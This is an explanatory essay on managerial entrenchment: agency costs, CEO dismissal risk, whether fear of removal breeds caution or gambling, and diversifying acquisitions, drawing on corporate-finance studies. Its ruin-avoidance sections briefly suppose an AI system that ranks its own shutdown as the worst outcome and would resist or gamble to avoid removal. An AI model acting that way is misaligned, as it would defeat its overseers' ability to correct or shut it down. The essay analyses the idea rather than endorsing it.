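# Managerial entrenchment and what it suggests about agents that resist removal

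## What is managerial entrenchment, and why would a manager fear removal?

Managerial entrenchment is the process by which the people who run a company become hard to remove. The term covers anything a manager does, or receives from others, that makes removal less likely or more costly for the shareholders, who own the company. A chief executive can entrench herself, for instance by running the business in a way that nobody else could easily take over. Lawmakers can also entrench her by passing a law that slows down anyone who tries to buy the company. Economists care about entrenchment because a manager who cannot easily lose her job can more freely use the shareholders' money as she likes.

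### Who can remove a chief executive

A large company usually has thousands of shareholders. Each share carries a claim on the profits and usually a vote. Thousands of people cannot run a business together, so they elect a board of directors, and the board hires the chief executive, sets her pay and can dismiss her. She controls the company but owns very little of it. Ma and Shleifer (2025) write in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that the people who run major companies often hold at most a percent or two of the shares, unless they founded or inherited the company.

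A chief executive can also lose her post against the board's wishes, through a hostile takeover. In a friendly takeover, the buyer first agrees terms with the board. In a hostile one, as GGI's *Friendly Versus Hostile Takeovers* (2026) explains, the buyer goes straight to the shareholders and offers them a premium for their shares, or campaigns to replace the directors. A hostile buyer usually replaces the manager too, according to Gormley and Matsa's *Playing it Safe?* (2014). Takeovers can therefore protect shareholders when the board does not. According to Stulz's *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), they play an important part in removing incompetent or entrenched managers whom the board has failed to discipline. The threat has at times been large. By a count that Ma and Shleifer cite, 143 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, lost their independence during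 the takeover boom of the 1980s (28 percent), though the figure does not separate hostile deals from friendly ones.

A board may reject a takeover bid because the price is too low, rather than to protect managers' jobs. The directors of Wendy's, the American hamburger chain, unanimously rejected a $1.4 billion hostile bid, according to CBS News' *Wendy's rejects $1.4 billion hostile takeover bid, saying it undervalues the company*. Their chairman also expressed confidence in the chief executive, which could suggest that they were protecting a colleague, but the bidders were offering $7.35 a share while the shares traded at $7.75. Shareholders could get more by selling on the stock exchange, although hopes of a higher bid may have been raising the market price. A bidder can also gain control after a refusal. In July 2026 the German fashion company Hugo Boss urged its shareholders to reject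 a €2.7 billion offer from its largest shareholder, Frasers Group, according to The Irish Times' *Hugo Boss urges shareholders to reject Mike Ashley's €2.7bn takeover bid* (2026). Frasers has since become the majority shareholder, according to Inside Retail's *Final offer*.

### The agency problem

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, could hardly be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Economists now call this the agency problem, a conflict that arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests and better information. The standard treatment, *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), defines an agency relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. Jensen and Meckling argue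 that if both sides pursue their own interests, there is good reason to think the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

Someone who owns all of a firm loses a dollar when she spends a dollar of its money on a grander office. If she sells 5 percent of the shares, the same dollar costs her 95 cents and the new shareholders pay the rest. If she holds only 1 percent, as is typical in a large company, it costs her one cent. Jensen and Meckling suspected that the most important conflict came from lost effort rather than from spending on carpets and office furniture. A manager who keeps little of the gain has little reason to look for profitable new ventures, and may avoid them because they bring work and anxiety.

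Owners can respond with audits, budget limits and pay that depends on results, which Jensen and Meckling group under monitoring. The manager can also bind herself, for example by promising in a contract to have outsiders audit the accounts, which is called bonding. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss, which is the loss that remains despite both. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs above zero do not make the arrangement wasteful, because managers who obey perfectly and for free do not exist.

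Ma and Shleifer sort the conflicts that economists have described into four kinds: low effort, perquisites such as a grander office, growth or diversification for its own sake, and outright self-dealing. Entrenchment lets these conflicts continue, so it doesn't really belong on the list as a fifth kind. A manager whom the owners can cheaply replace will not get away with much. In Jensen and Meckling's account, the gap between what the manager does and what the owners want grows with the cost of replacing her. The gap stays small if the job needs little firm-specific knowledge, outsiders can easily judge her work, and finding a successor is cheap.

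A manager who wants more freedom therefore has a reason to raise the cost of being replaced. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management Entrenchment* (1989) offers a theory of how managers do this through manager-specific investments, which are investments of the firm's money that are worth more under the present manager than under any replacement. In one of their everyday examples, a secretary uses the employer's resources to become irreplaceable by designing a filing system that nobody else can figure out.

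Some legal scholars reject the principal-agent model itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* describes it as one of two "hegemonic" ideas in academic corporate law, and as part of the intellectual foundation of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that companies exist to serve their shareholders. This objection bears more on how to judge entrenchment than on why a manager would resist removal. If a company also owes something to its workers or creditors, a manager who resists removal by the shareholders may sometimes be helping those groups.

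### One job against forty shares

A manager fears removal partly because she carries a risk that shareholders have mostly shed by spreading their money across companies. Jensen and Meckling cite a 1968 estimate that dividing one's savings equally among 40 randomly chosen New York shares removes about 55 percent of the risk, measured by how widely returns vary. If one of those companies collapses, the investor loses 2.5 percent of her savings, while the chief executive loses her salary, whatever she had put into the company's shares, and probably her reputation.

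Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, call a manager's risk of losing her job, income and reputation "employment risk". She cannot spread this risk as an investor spreads a portfolio, because she cannot hold small shares of many chief executives' jobs. Shareholders with diversified portfolios want the company to take any gamble with a good enough average return. If they want less risk, they can rearrange their own portfolios, at least in well-functioning capital markets, so they gain nothing when the manager reduces the firm's risk. The manager does gain, because her job becomes safer.

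This complicates the usual remedy for the agency problem, which is to give the manager more shares. Owning more shares makes her care more about profit, but it also ties more of her wealth to the firm that employs her. Gormley and Matsa argue that a larger stake, or a greater danger of dismissal for poor results, may therefore make her more cautious than shareholders would like. Consistent with this, *Do Managerial Motives Influence Firm Risk Reduction Strategies?* (1995) reports that chief executives with more of their personal wealth in the firm's shares tend to diversify the firm. This correlation alone cannot show that dislike of risk is the cause.

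### Risk aversion, rents and ruin avoidance

A manager may resist removal because she dislikes risk, because she has a very good job, or because she thinks no reward could justify losing it. In an invented example that distinguishes these motives, a manager chooses between two plans for the company. The safe plan pays her 100 for certain. The risky plan has a 90 percent chance of paying her 110 and a 10 percent chance of failing. If it fails, the board dismisses her and she is left with 25, the value to her of the next-best job she could find.

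A risk-neutral manager cares only about the average outcome. For her, the risky plan is worth 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 25 = 101.5, which is more than 100, so she takes the risk.

**Risk aversion** means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each further unit is worth less than the one before. A common model sets the value of an amount equal to its square root. The first 25 units are worth 5 to the manager, and the next 75 add only 5 more. The safe plan is worth √100 = 10 to her. The risky plan is worth 0.9 × √110 + 0.1 × √25, or about 9.94, so she refuses it.

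She refuses only narrowly, and more money can change her mind. If success pays 115, the risky plan rises to 10.15 and she accepts. She also accepts at the original pay of 110 if severance pay, which she receives on dismissal, raises the value of dismissal from 25 to 49 and the plan to 10.14. Smaller offers would also be enough, either a success payment of about 111.5 or a dismissal worth about 31.5. Of these two smaller offers, the severance costs shareholders about half as much on average (0.65 against 1.35), because the manager receives it when she has least and values money most. The example leaves out any effect of severance on how hard she works.

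**Rents** are what an agent gets from its post beyond its best alternative. The manager in the example earns 100 under the safe plan and could get 25 elsewhere, so her rent is 75. The fear of losing it can make her cautious even if she is risk-neutral. The risk-neutral manager accepted a 10 percent chance of dismissal, but at 12 percent the risky plan's average payoff falls to 99.8 and she prefers the safe plan. If her next-best job were worth 90, she would lose much less by being dismissed and would accept any chance of dismissal below 50 percent.

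Rents also give her a reason to spend the company's money on keeping her job. Suppose she has chosen the risky plan and can cut the chance of dismissal from 10 percent to 5, which is worth 4.25 to her. If she owns one percent of the shares, she could spend up to 425 of the company's money on this before the loss on her own shares outweighed the gain. Shleifer and Vishny build their theory on this motive. They write that a manager who collects rents "will do what he can to keep" the job, and they reach that result without assuming risk aversion. They deliberately leave open whether managers ultimately want wealth, fame or perquisites, since a secure post helps with all of these.

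**Ruin avoidance** is different in kind. A ruin-avoiding agent ranks removal as its worst outcome and avoids it regardless of what it could gain otherwise. In the simplest version, a manager compares plans only by their worst outcomes. The worst outcome is 100 under the safe plan and 25, from dismissal, under the risky plan, so she refuses the risky plan. Raising the reward for success from 110 to a million, or cutting the chance of dismissal to one in a million, would not change her choice, because the worst outcome would still be 25. Only changing what dismissal is worth to her would help. If severance made it worth 100, the risky plan's worst outcome would be no worse than the safe plan's, and she would no longer have a reason to refuse.

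| Manager | Choice in the original example | Chance of dismissal at which she becomes indifferent | Success pay at which she becomes indifferent | Value of dismissal at which she becomes indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risky plan | 11.8% | 108.3 | 10 |
| Risk-averse (square root) | Safe plan | 8.9% | 111.4 | 31.4 |
| Looks only at the worst outcome | Safe plan | Refuses at any chance above zero | None | 100 |

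*Each threshold changes one number and keeps the others as in the original example.*

Even the 100 in the last row depends on the manager measuring the harm of dismissal in money. With enough severance, dismissal is no longer her worst outcome, and she stops behaving like a ruin-avoiding agent. No amount of money would have this effect on an agent that always ranks removal last, such as an AI system that ranked its own shutdown this way.

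The worst-outcome rule also fails when no plan is perfectly safe, which is always the case in a real company. If the safer plan has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal, both plans have the same worst outcome, so a manager who considers only that outcome cannot choose between them. A fully ruin-avoiding agent would pick the plan with the smaller chance of removal and consider pay only to break a tie.

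An observer can easily confuse these motives. The risk-averse manager and the one who considers only the worst outcome both pick the safe plan, and so does the risk-neutral manager when the chance of dismissal is 12 percent. The observer can tell them apart only by changing the terms and seeing which managers change their choice.

Research on companies mostly concerns risk aversion and rents. Gormley and Matsa name three managerial preferences on which theories of the agency problem tend to focus: a taste for private benefits, a reluctance to exert effort and an attitude to risk. They don't list ruin avoidance. That would probably be a strange assumption to make about chief executives, who take the job knowing that the board may dismiss them and so appear to accept that chance in return for something. When they turn cautious or fight off a buyer, we learn about agents who would probably accept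 some risk of removal if offered enough. We would need a separate argument to apply this evidence to an agent that would not accept that risk for anything.

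## What does dismissal cost a manager, and does fear of it breed caution or gambling?

The chief executive of a large American company probably faces a 1 to 3 percent chance of dismissal in a typical year. A dismissed executive may lose several years' pay, but many find other work, and companies seem to pay more to executives who face a higher risk of dismissal. Fear of dismissal can still change how a chief executive runs the company, and whether it makes her cautious or reckless depends largely on how close she already is to losing her job.

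### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Counts of departures overstate the risk of dismissal, because most chief executives leave for other reasons. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026) reports 234 departures in 2025 among companies in 13 stock indices. In the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 59 firms appointed a new chief executive that year, tying 2017 and 2020 for the most since 2010, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). Herbst-Bayliss and Binnie (2025), in *The most precarious job in America's boardrooms*, wrote that companies were "removing" their chief executives at the fastest rate in two decades, but their figure of at least 41 S&P 500 exits by late July 2025 covers all exits, not only dismissals.

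According to StrongYes' *CEO turnover global record 2025*, boards removed only 9 percent of the chief executives who left in 2025, while 32 percent left in planned successions and 26 percent retired. The 9 percent figure is second-hand, and about a third of departures fall into none of these groups. OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025) summarises research finding that 12.5 percent of S&P 500 companies changed chief executive that year. If 9 percent of those changes were removals, boards openly removed about 1 in 90 S&P 500 chief executives.

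Academic estimates are higher, partly because companies almost never announce a firing and researchers try to find the hidden cases. In a 2012 working paper, Peters and Wagner count a departure as forced if press reports describe the executive as fired, forced out or leaving under pressure. They also count any departure by an executive under 60, unless the reports point to death, poor health, a new job or a retirement announced at least six months ahead. By this definition, 740 of 3,207 departures between 1993 and 2009 were forced, or 23 percent. Their data cover nearly all of the S&P 1500, a broader index, so roughly 3 percent of chief executives were forced out each year.

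Neither figure is very firm. Gentry et al. (2021) point out that researchers classify departures using their own judgement, and that nobody has made sure different studies treat the same event alike. The definition can matter a lot. *How Costly is Corporate Bankruptcy for the CEO?* (Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang, 2016) classed 18 percent of departures from bankrupt companies as forced under a strict definition, and 44 percent after adding people under 60 who had left for personal reasons or "to pursue other interests". If dismissal looks rare simply because directors are reluctant to fire, its rarity should not reassure shareholders.

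### What a dismissed manager loses

Fee and Hadlock (2004), in *Management turnover across the corporate hierarchy*, studied the top five executives at 443 large firms from 1993 through 1998. A significant number of those who lost their jobs eventually found new ones, but with lower pay and at smaller firms, according to MSUToday's *MSU professors find CEOs and non-CEO execs get fired at the same* (2005). Executives just below the top lost their jobs at least as often as chief executives did, and were more likely to lose them when the chief executive was fired. Hadlock noted that this gives them a reason to help the chief executive stay, either by improving the firm's performance or by entrenching her.

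Bankruptcies show the losses more clearly, because researchers can follow everyone who was in charge beforehand. Eckbo and colleagues traced the chief executives of 322 large American companies that filed between 1996 and 2007 for Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Eighty-six percent of those who held the post three years before the filing had left by the end of the year after the company emerged from bankruptcy (or earlier, if a buyer took it over or it closed).

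About a third still had executive jobs, at the same company or another, and their median change in pay was zero. The rest became consultants or outside directors, or retired. Their median loss was $7.2 million, or 4.6 times their old annual pay. This is the present value, at the time, of all the pay they would have lost up to age 65, using a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

The $7.2 million figure is more likely to overstate than understate what bankruptcy did to their careers. Some of these executives wanted to retire anyway, and Eckbo and colleagues assigned an income of zero to anyone for whom they found no new work. There is also no control group of similar managers whose companies survived. Executives who lead companies into bankruptcy may be less able than others, or may work in declining industries, and in either case their prospects would have been poor even without the filing.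 *Control Benefits and CEO Discipline in Automatic Bankruptcy Auctions* (Eckbo and Thorburn, 2002) found a median income loss of 40 percent in Sweden, where a bankruptcy filing automatically ends the chief executive's employment.

Executives of failing companies also lose money on their shares. Among those who stayed until the American filings, the median holding fell from about $11 million three years before the filing to about $2 million in the year before it, and most of the rest was then lost too. These losses are not part of the cost of dismissal, because a manager whom the board replaces keeps her shares, and they may even rise if her successor is better. The losses give her a reason to prevent the company from failing, but not to resist removal.

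The median executive who stayed also kept about 3 percent of the company throughout its decline, which suggests that most did not sell. An executive who thought the company's failure would ruin them would have had a strong reason to sell early, although insider-trading law or the alarm a sale would cause may have deterred some.

### The price of a riskier post

If executives dislike the risk of dismissal but will accept it for money, riskier posts should pay more. This is hard to test because a manager's weakness may both raise the risk of dismissal and lower pay. Peters and Wagner (2014), in *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium*, therefore use dismissal risk that comes from changes in the industry, which may lead a board to fire a competent chief executive because her skills no longer fit. They find that one extra percentage point of dismissal risk goes with about 7 percent more pay, measured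 by its value to the executive.

If a 1 percent chance of dismissal is worth 7 percent of a year's pay, a risk-neutral manager values dismissal as a loss of about seven years' pay (0.07 ÷ 0.01). That is higher than the 4.6 years in the bankruptcy study, but the two estimates are compatible because a risk-averse manager would ask for more than her average loss. Managers who accept the risk in return for higher pay are not behaving as ruin-avoiding agents would.

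The estimate assumes that industry risk affects pay only through the risk of dismissal. But volatile industries might also need more talented managers, who would be paid more anyway. Peters and Wagner adjust for several signs of skill, which reduces this problem but probably can't eliminate it. They also note that Hayes, Hillegeist and Keating found lower, not higher, pay at companies with a greater risk of financial distress.

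Peters and Wagner find that chief executives' pay rises with their risk of dismissal. If powerful chief executives could set both their own pay and their own job security, pay would fall as that risk rose, so Peters and Wagner reject this model of entrenchment in the published paper. Their finding is good evidence that entrenchment does not explain most differences in pay between industries, but weaker evidence about individuals. Within any one industry, a few entrenched chief executives could still have high pay and safe jobs, and a method that relies on differences in industry risk would mostly miss them. Peters and Wagner accept that some do exist.

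### How the same fear can lead to caution or gambling

Suppose the board keeps a chief executive if the company's result for the year passes a threshold, and dismisses her otherwise. The result follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and its standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around the expected one. She cannot change the expected result, but she can choose the standard deviation, for example by insuring against losses or by betting on an untested product. Her chance of keeping the job is

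Φ((expected result − threshold) ÷ standard deviation),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z.

If the expected result is 10 above the threshold, cutting the standard deviation from 20 to 10 raises her chance of survival from Φ(0.5), or 69 percent, to Φ(1), or 84 percent. She loses the job only in an unusually bad year, and the cut makes such years rarer. If the expected result is 10 below the threshold, the same cut lowers her chance from 31 percent to 16, because she needs an unusually good year to survive and those become rarer too.

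| Expected result relative to the threshold | Chance of survival, standard deviation 20 | Chance of survival, standard deviation 10 | Effect of playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 above | 97.7% | over 99.9% | +2.3 points |
| 10 above | 69% | 84% | +15 points |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | none |
| 10 below | 31% | 16% | −15 points |
| 40 below | 2.3% | under 0.1% | −2.3 points |

Both responses can cost the shareholders money. The manager who is 10 above the threshold would give up as much as 5 of the expected result to cut the standard deviation from 20 to 10, since her chance of survival would still be 69 percent. The manager who is 10 below would give up as much as 10 to raise it from 10 to 20. She would knowingly choose a bad bet because the good bets available to her are too small to save her.

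The only two outcomes here are keeping the post and losing it, so anyone who prefers to keep it will want the plan with the best chance of survival, whatever their attitude to risk. This holds for a risk-neutral manager protecting her rents and for a ruin-avoiding agent. We therefore shouldn't expect a ruin-avoiding agent to be cautious in general, because it will gamble if it expects every safe plan to end in removal.

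### What fund managers do when they fall behind

Mutual fund managers, who invest other people's savings, are useful for testing this because researchers can use the shares they hold to estimate how much risk they meant to take. A manager whose fund is behind at mid-year has two conflicting incentives. Funds that finish the year near the top attract a lot of new money, while a fund in the middle that slips further loses much less. Since her pay tends to rise with the size of the fund, she has a reason to gamble on catching up. But fund companies also fire managers like her, which may be a reason to avoid another bad result. Economists call this second incentive a career concern, meaning any effect that today's results have on a person's future jobs. In a 1999 study of fund managers, Chevalier and Ellison called the wish to avoid termination the most important career concern.

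Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested whether the reward for catching up leads trailing managers to take more risk than leading ones. They found no difference from 1980 to 1985, but trailing managers took more risk from 1986 to 1991. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, offer an explanation for the change. When the stock market rises, savers put a lot of new money into funds and companies close few of them, so the reward for catching up should dominate. When the market falls, little new money comes in and jobs are harder to keep and to replace, so the fear of dismissal should dominate. Rising markets were much more common in the later period.

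The May 2008 version of Kempf and colleagues' paper uses 18,924 yearly observations of American share funds from 1980 to 2003. To measure how much risk managers intended to take, they looked at the shares each fund held in the second half of the year and assumed that each share would be as volatile as it had been in the first half. Trailing managers raised their risk more than the leaders did in years when the market was up by mid-year, and less in years when it was down. In the down years, the gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked managers was about a tenth of the average fund's risk. The pattern was statistically significant in 17 of the 24 years and significantly reversed in only one. When all the years are pooled, the two effects cancel out.

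This probably doesn't contradict the threshold calculation, in which a manager in danger gambles, because a manager can be behind without being below the threshold. Kempf and colleagues count everyone in the bottom half of the ranking as trailing, and fund companies surely don't fire half their managers each year. Most trailing managers would probably survive if they avoided a disaster, which puts them closer to the "10 above" row of the table.

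Part of the pattern could also arise because funds drift back towards an ordinary portfolio. In a falling market, the leading funds tend to have held safer shares than the trailing ones. If both then return to a more ordinary mix, the leaders' risk will rise relative to the others', whether or not any manager fears dismissal. In a rising market, the same drift would raise the trailing funds' relative risk and look like gambling by their managers. Kempf and colleagues adjust for managers' reactions to unexpected changes in risk, which may correct for some of this drift, but it isn't clear that it corrects for all of it.

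*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* looks at more than the two halves of the ranking, and its results fit the threshold calculation better. It reports a roughly U-shaped relationship between past performance and risk. Managers who are far behind are more likely to be fired and more likely to increase their risk, as the calculation predicts. Managers who are far ahead also increase their risk. The calculation alone does not predict this, but it does imply that a very safe manager gains almost nothing from caution (2.3 points in the table) and so is free to chase higher pay. Other things equal, risk falls as the danger of dismissal rises, so caution seems to be the usual response, except among managers who are far behind.

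### Chief executives mostly turn cautious

The evidence on industrial companies supports the same conclusion. Chakraborty, Sheikh and Subramanian (2007), in *Termination risk and managerial risk taking*, find that a 10 percent increase in their measure of termination risk goes with a 5 to 23 percent fall in the volatility of the median firm's share returns. Many chief executives hold stock options, which encourage risk because they pay off when the shares rise and cost the holder nothing further when the shares fall. Fear of dismissal appeared to cancel this encouragement for executives whom the board would probably fire if an investment failed.

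Volatility probably leads to dismissals, since Peters and Wagner find more of them where conditions are volatile. But that would make high dismissal risk and high volatility go together, and Chakraborty, Sheikh and Subramanian found the opposite. This reverse causation would therefore tend to hide a cautious response to dismissal risk rather than create the appearance of one.

Cziraki and Xu (2014), in *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, estimate the risk of dismissal from the length of the chief executive's employment contract. They also find that returns are more volatile at firms whose chief executives have more secure jobs. The difference is especially large in firm-specific volatility, which managers can influence most. However, companies choose how long a contract to offer, and a company with risky plans might offer a longer one to attract a good candidate, which could explain some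 of the correlation.

We can learn little from averages like these about the few executives who are close to dismissal. Jensen and Meckling gave a reason to expect gambling at companies in distress. Limited liability leaves any further losses to creditors, so shareholders have little left to lose and gain from a switch to riskier projects. Eckbo and Thorburn reply that shareholders need the chief executive to make the switch, and she may not want to. Running the company gives her private benefits, a form of rent, and a bankruptcy filing in Sweden would end them at once. So she may prefer to invest conservatively and keep the company out of bankruptcy for as long as she can.

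Under the threshold calculation, both views can be right at different times. A manager who wants only to keep her post should invest conservatively as long as the company will probably survive that way. Once it probably won't, she should favor gambling, as the shareholders do.

### What decides which effect wins

Whether a manager gambles depends mostly on where she stands relative to the threshold for dismissal, but even one who expects to be dismissed may avoid risk if a spectacular failure would be much worse for her than an ordinary one. Economists call a last desperate bet "gambling for resurrection". Kempf and colleagues argue that it mainly tempts short-sighted managers, because a catastrophe can destroy a manager's reputation and any chance of another job in the industry.

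Suppose a result more than 30 below the threshold ends the manager's career, while a narrower miss means she loses only her present job. If her expected result is 10 below the threshold, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 raises her chance of keeping the job by 15 points, from 16 percent to 31. It also raises the chance of a career-ending result by almost 14 points, from 2 percent to 16. She is better off playing safe if the further loss from ending her career, beyond that of an ordinary dismissal, is more than about 1.1 times the loss from the dismissal itself. A manager with good prospects elsewhere may therefore accept a quiet dismissal to protect her reputation, while one who believes that nobody will hire her again has nothing further to lose and will gamble.

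The reward for success can also affect whether a manager is cautious or gambles, as it seems to for fund managers in rising markets. None of this gives a chief executive a reason to change the company's risk unless the board's decision to keep or dismiss her depends on results. In 2024, 18 percent of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed chief executive, against 7 percent of the rest, according to OAIMA. In 2025 the gap nearly closed, to 14 percent against 12. These figures include retirements, so they may understate the link between poor results and dismissal. If the link has weakened, a chief executive who wants to keep her job has less to gain from caution or gambling, and more to gain from making herself hard to replace.

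## Do managers diversify their firms to protect their jobs?

A chief executive who wants a safer job can have her company buy a firm in a different industry, which economists call a diversifying acquisition. This makes a bad year in one business less likely to bring down the whole company. Some managers seem to diversify partly to protect themselves, particularly when their firms face a new danger. But researchers still dispute the best-known early evidence, and managers have other reasons to buy unrelated businesses.

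### Why shareholders don't need the lower risk

Suppose two firms of equal value have independent returns, each with a standard deviation of 30 percent. If they merge, the combined firm's standard deviation is 30 ÷ √2, or about 21 percent, because one business often does well while the other does badly. But a shareholder can get the same 21 percent by putting half her money into each firm, without paying the premium that a buyer usually pays for control.

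The manager has no such alternative. Suppose the board dismisses her if the year's return falls at least 30 percentage points below what it expected. The merger cuts her chance of dismissal from 16 percent to 8, provided she runs the combined firm. If dismissal would cost her $10 million, the merger is worth about $800,000 to her, even if she is risk-neutral. If she owns 1 percent of the shares, and so bears 1 percent of any loss, she gains overall as long as the merger costs shareholders less than $80 million.

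Conglomerate mergers, which join unrelated businesses, were nevertheless common and persistent. Amihud and Lev proposed that managers pursued them to reduce their own employment risk. They treated this added safety as a perquisite, like a larger office.

### The dispute over Amihud and Lev's tests

If managers diversify for their own sake, they should do it more when no shareholder owns enough of the company to stop them. Amihud and Lev tested this idea in two ways with data from the 1960s, and both results were consistent with it. Researchers widely cite their paper as evidence that managers will pursue unrelated mergers unless large shareholders watch them closely.

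Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, reexamined Amihud and Lev's data and added new data from the 1980s. Neither set supported the original conclusions or the broader belief that monitoring by owners affects managers' strategies or their firms' performance.

The *Strategic Management Journal*, which had published this re-test, carried two replies the following year. In *Does corporate ownership structure affect its strategy towards diversification?*, Amihud and Lev (1999) maintained that companies with more concentrated ownership are less diversified, and that diversification generally reduces a firm's value while narrowing its focus increases it. Denis, Denis and Sarin (1999) reviewed the existing studies in *Agency theory and the influence of equity ownership structure on corporate diversification* and concluded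 that, on balance, the studies strongly supported the view that ownership influences strategy. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1999) responded in *Ownership structure and corporate strategy* that they found no reason to revise the conclusion of their re-test. They argued that financial economists and strategy researchers interpret the same results differently because they start from different beliefs and methods.

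Boyd, Gove and Hitt (2005), in *Consequences of measurement problems in strategic management research*, attribute the conflicting findings largely to measurement error. Random errors in measuring ownership or diversification usually make a real relationship look weaker, so a failure to replicate it may be only weak evidence against it. But firm size could produce a correlation between scattered ownership and diversification that has nothing to do with managers' fears of losing their jobs. Chen and Ho (2000) find that larger firms in Singapore are more diversified than smaller ones. A tenth of a large firm also costs more than a tenth of a small one, so large firms will tend to have both scattered shareholders and many lines of business.

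Changes in the law offer a cleaner test of whether outside pressure restrains managers, because legislatures choose the timing. Gormley and Matsa report that diversifying acquisitions rose by more than a quarter after states passed antitakeover laws. So Lane and colleagues are probably wrong if they mean that outside pressure makes no difference. However, this doesn't show that managers were protecting their jobs, because a manager who enjoyed running a bigger company would also buy more once takeovers became harder.

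It isn't clear that the mergers of the 1960s harmed shareholders either. *A Re-Examination of the Conglomerate Merger Wave in the 1960s* found that firms bidding for unrelated businesses in that decade earned positive abnormal returns, meaning that their shares did better than market movements alone would predict. The managers may still have wanted safety, but their shareholders don't seem to have lost money as a result.

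Mergers also often fail to make firms safer. *Merger Strategies and Capital Market Risk* examined 297 large mergers and found that all kinds, including conglomerate mergers, were associated with substantial increases in unsystematic risk, the part of a share's volatility that comes from the firm itself rather than the market. Loderer, Lewellen and Rosenfeld (1989), in *Mergers, executive risk reduction and stockholder wealth*, found no evidence that the mergers they studied typically lowered risk, or that those that did were especially costly for shareholders. The fall from 30 percent to 21 depends on both businesses carrying on as before, but the buyer may borrow heavily or struggle to run what it has bought. A manager could still expect more safety than she gets, but these results make it unlikely that self-protection explains mergers in general. A better test is to look at the managers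 who have most to lose.

### How a manager's own wealth affects her choice

A manager who owns more of the company bears more of the loss from a bad acquisition. If she owned 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the most she would let shareholders lose to protect her job would fall from $80 million to $8 million.

The benefit she gets from lower risk depends on the share of her own wealth that is in the firm, not on the percentage of the company she owns. A common formula values a risky return at its average minus ½ × *A* × variance, where *A* measures risk aversion. If *A* = 2, a manager with half of her wealth in the firm and the rest in safe assets would, over one year, accept a merger that cut the standard deviation of the firm's return from 30 percent to 21 as long as it destroyed no more than 2.25 percent of the firm's value. If only a tenth of her wealth were in the firm, the limit would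 be 0.45 percent.

This may explain why studies of managers' shareholdings seem to disagree. Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Agency Problems, Equity Ownership, and Corporate Diversification*, find less diversification at firms where managers own more of the equity, whereas *Do Managerial Motives Influence Firm Risk Reduction Strategies?* links more diversification to the chief executive's personal wealth in the firm. In the second study, chief executives who specialise in the firm's existing technology tend to buy similar technologies, but tend to diversify once they have many years vested. The study also finds that firms move into new lines of business when their existing ones perform poorly. A manager who feared dismissal might sensibly do this, but so might one who cared only about shareholders.

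Chen and Ho describe an argument that insiders with large stakes avoided diversification when it was costly to shareholders, but were the first to diversify when the cost was negligible, possibly to reduce their own exposure to the firm.

A manager with a large pension stands to lose much of it if the firm fails, but gains little from it if the firm does well. A study that Butt (2018) summarises in *Managerial Risk-Taking Incentives and Merger Decisions (Digest Summary)* finds that chief executives with larger pensions and more deferred pay are more likely to make mergers that reduce the firm's risk, even when shareholders don't benefit. But a dismissed executive usually keeps the pension she has earned, so these managers may have feared the firm's collapse more than losing their jobs.

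Douka and Holmen (2000), in *Managerial ownership and risk-reducing acquisitions*, conclude that managers make risk-reducing acquisitions when their firm-specific human capital (skills worth more at their present firm than elsewhere) is at risk. But such acquisitions raised the firm's value where managers owned shares, so protecting the manager need not hurt the owners.

### What firms do when they learn of a new danger

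All of these correlations could arise because cautious people choose both a secure pension and a cautious strategy. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, therefore looked for a risk that managers hadn't chosen. The US government regularly publishes a list of substances that cause or may cause cancer. When it adds a chemical, firms whose workers have already handled that chemical may face large claims years later. Managers would have had asbestos in mind, since litigation over it has bankrupted at least 85 firms.

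Gormley and Matsa identified the firms at risk using a survey of 4,490 American workplaces from 1981 to 1983, which recorded the substances workers came into contact with, including many that nobody yet thought hazardous. They count a firm as exposed if at least 7.5 percent of the workers surveyed in its industry had contact with a newly listed chemical. The March 2010 version of their paper compares 2,209 exposed firms with 8,373 unexposed ones in similar industries. The two groups looked much alike before the listings. The listings had no detectable effect on the exposed firms' current cash flow, so the managers were reacting to a possible future loss rather than a past one.

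Exposed firms' assets grew by about 10 percent more than those of other firms, beginning in the year of the listing and continuing for two or three years. Acquisitions accounted for at least 47 percent of the extra growth. Exposed firms increased their purchases of businesses with no apparent overlap with their own by 5.5 percent. The firms they bought were on average 39 percent larger than those bought by unexposed firms, carried less debt and produced more cash for their size.

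Among the quarter of firms at greatest risk of bankruptcy, exposed firms' assets grew by 38 percent more than those of unexposed firms with similar risk, but there was no extra growth among the quarter at least risk. If managers had been ruin-avoiding agents, those at the safer firms should have wanted more protection too, whatever it cost shareholders. Some may have wanted it and met resistance from shareholders, but the pattern looks more like managers seeking protection when they think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

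Shareholders might also have wanted this growth. A larger firm with steady cash flow is less likely to fall into distress and lose skilled workers and valuable relationships. Gormley and Matsa think this may explain some of the growth but doubt that it explains all of it. Any business the firm buys can also be used to pay the injured workers, which benefits them at the shareholders' expense. The exposed firms paid premiums almost 14 percentage points higher than other buyers did, and their shares fell by an average of 1.35 percent around the announcement, after adjusting for market movements.

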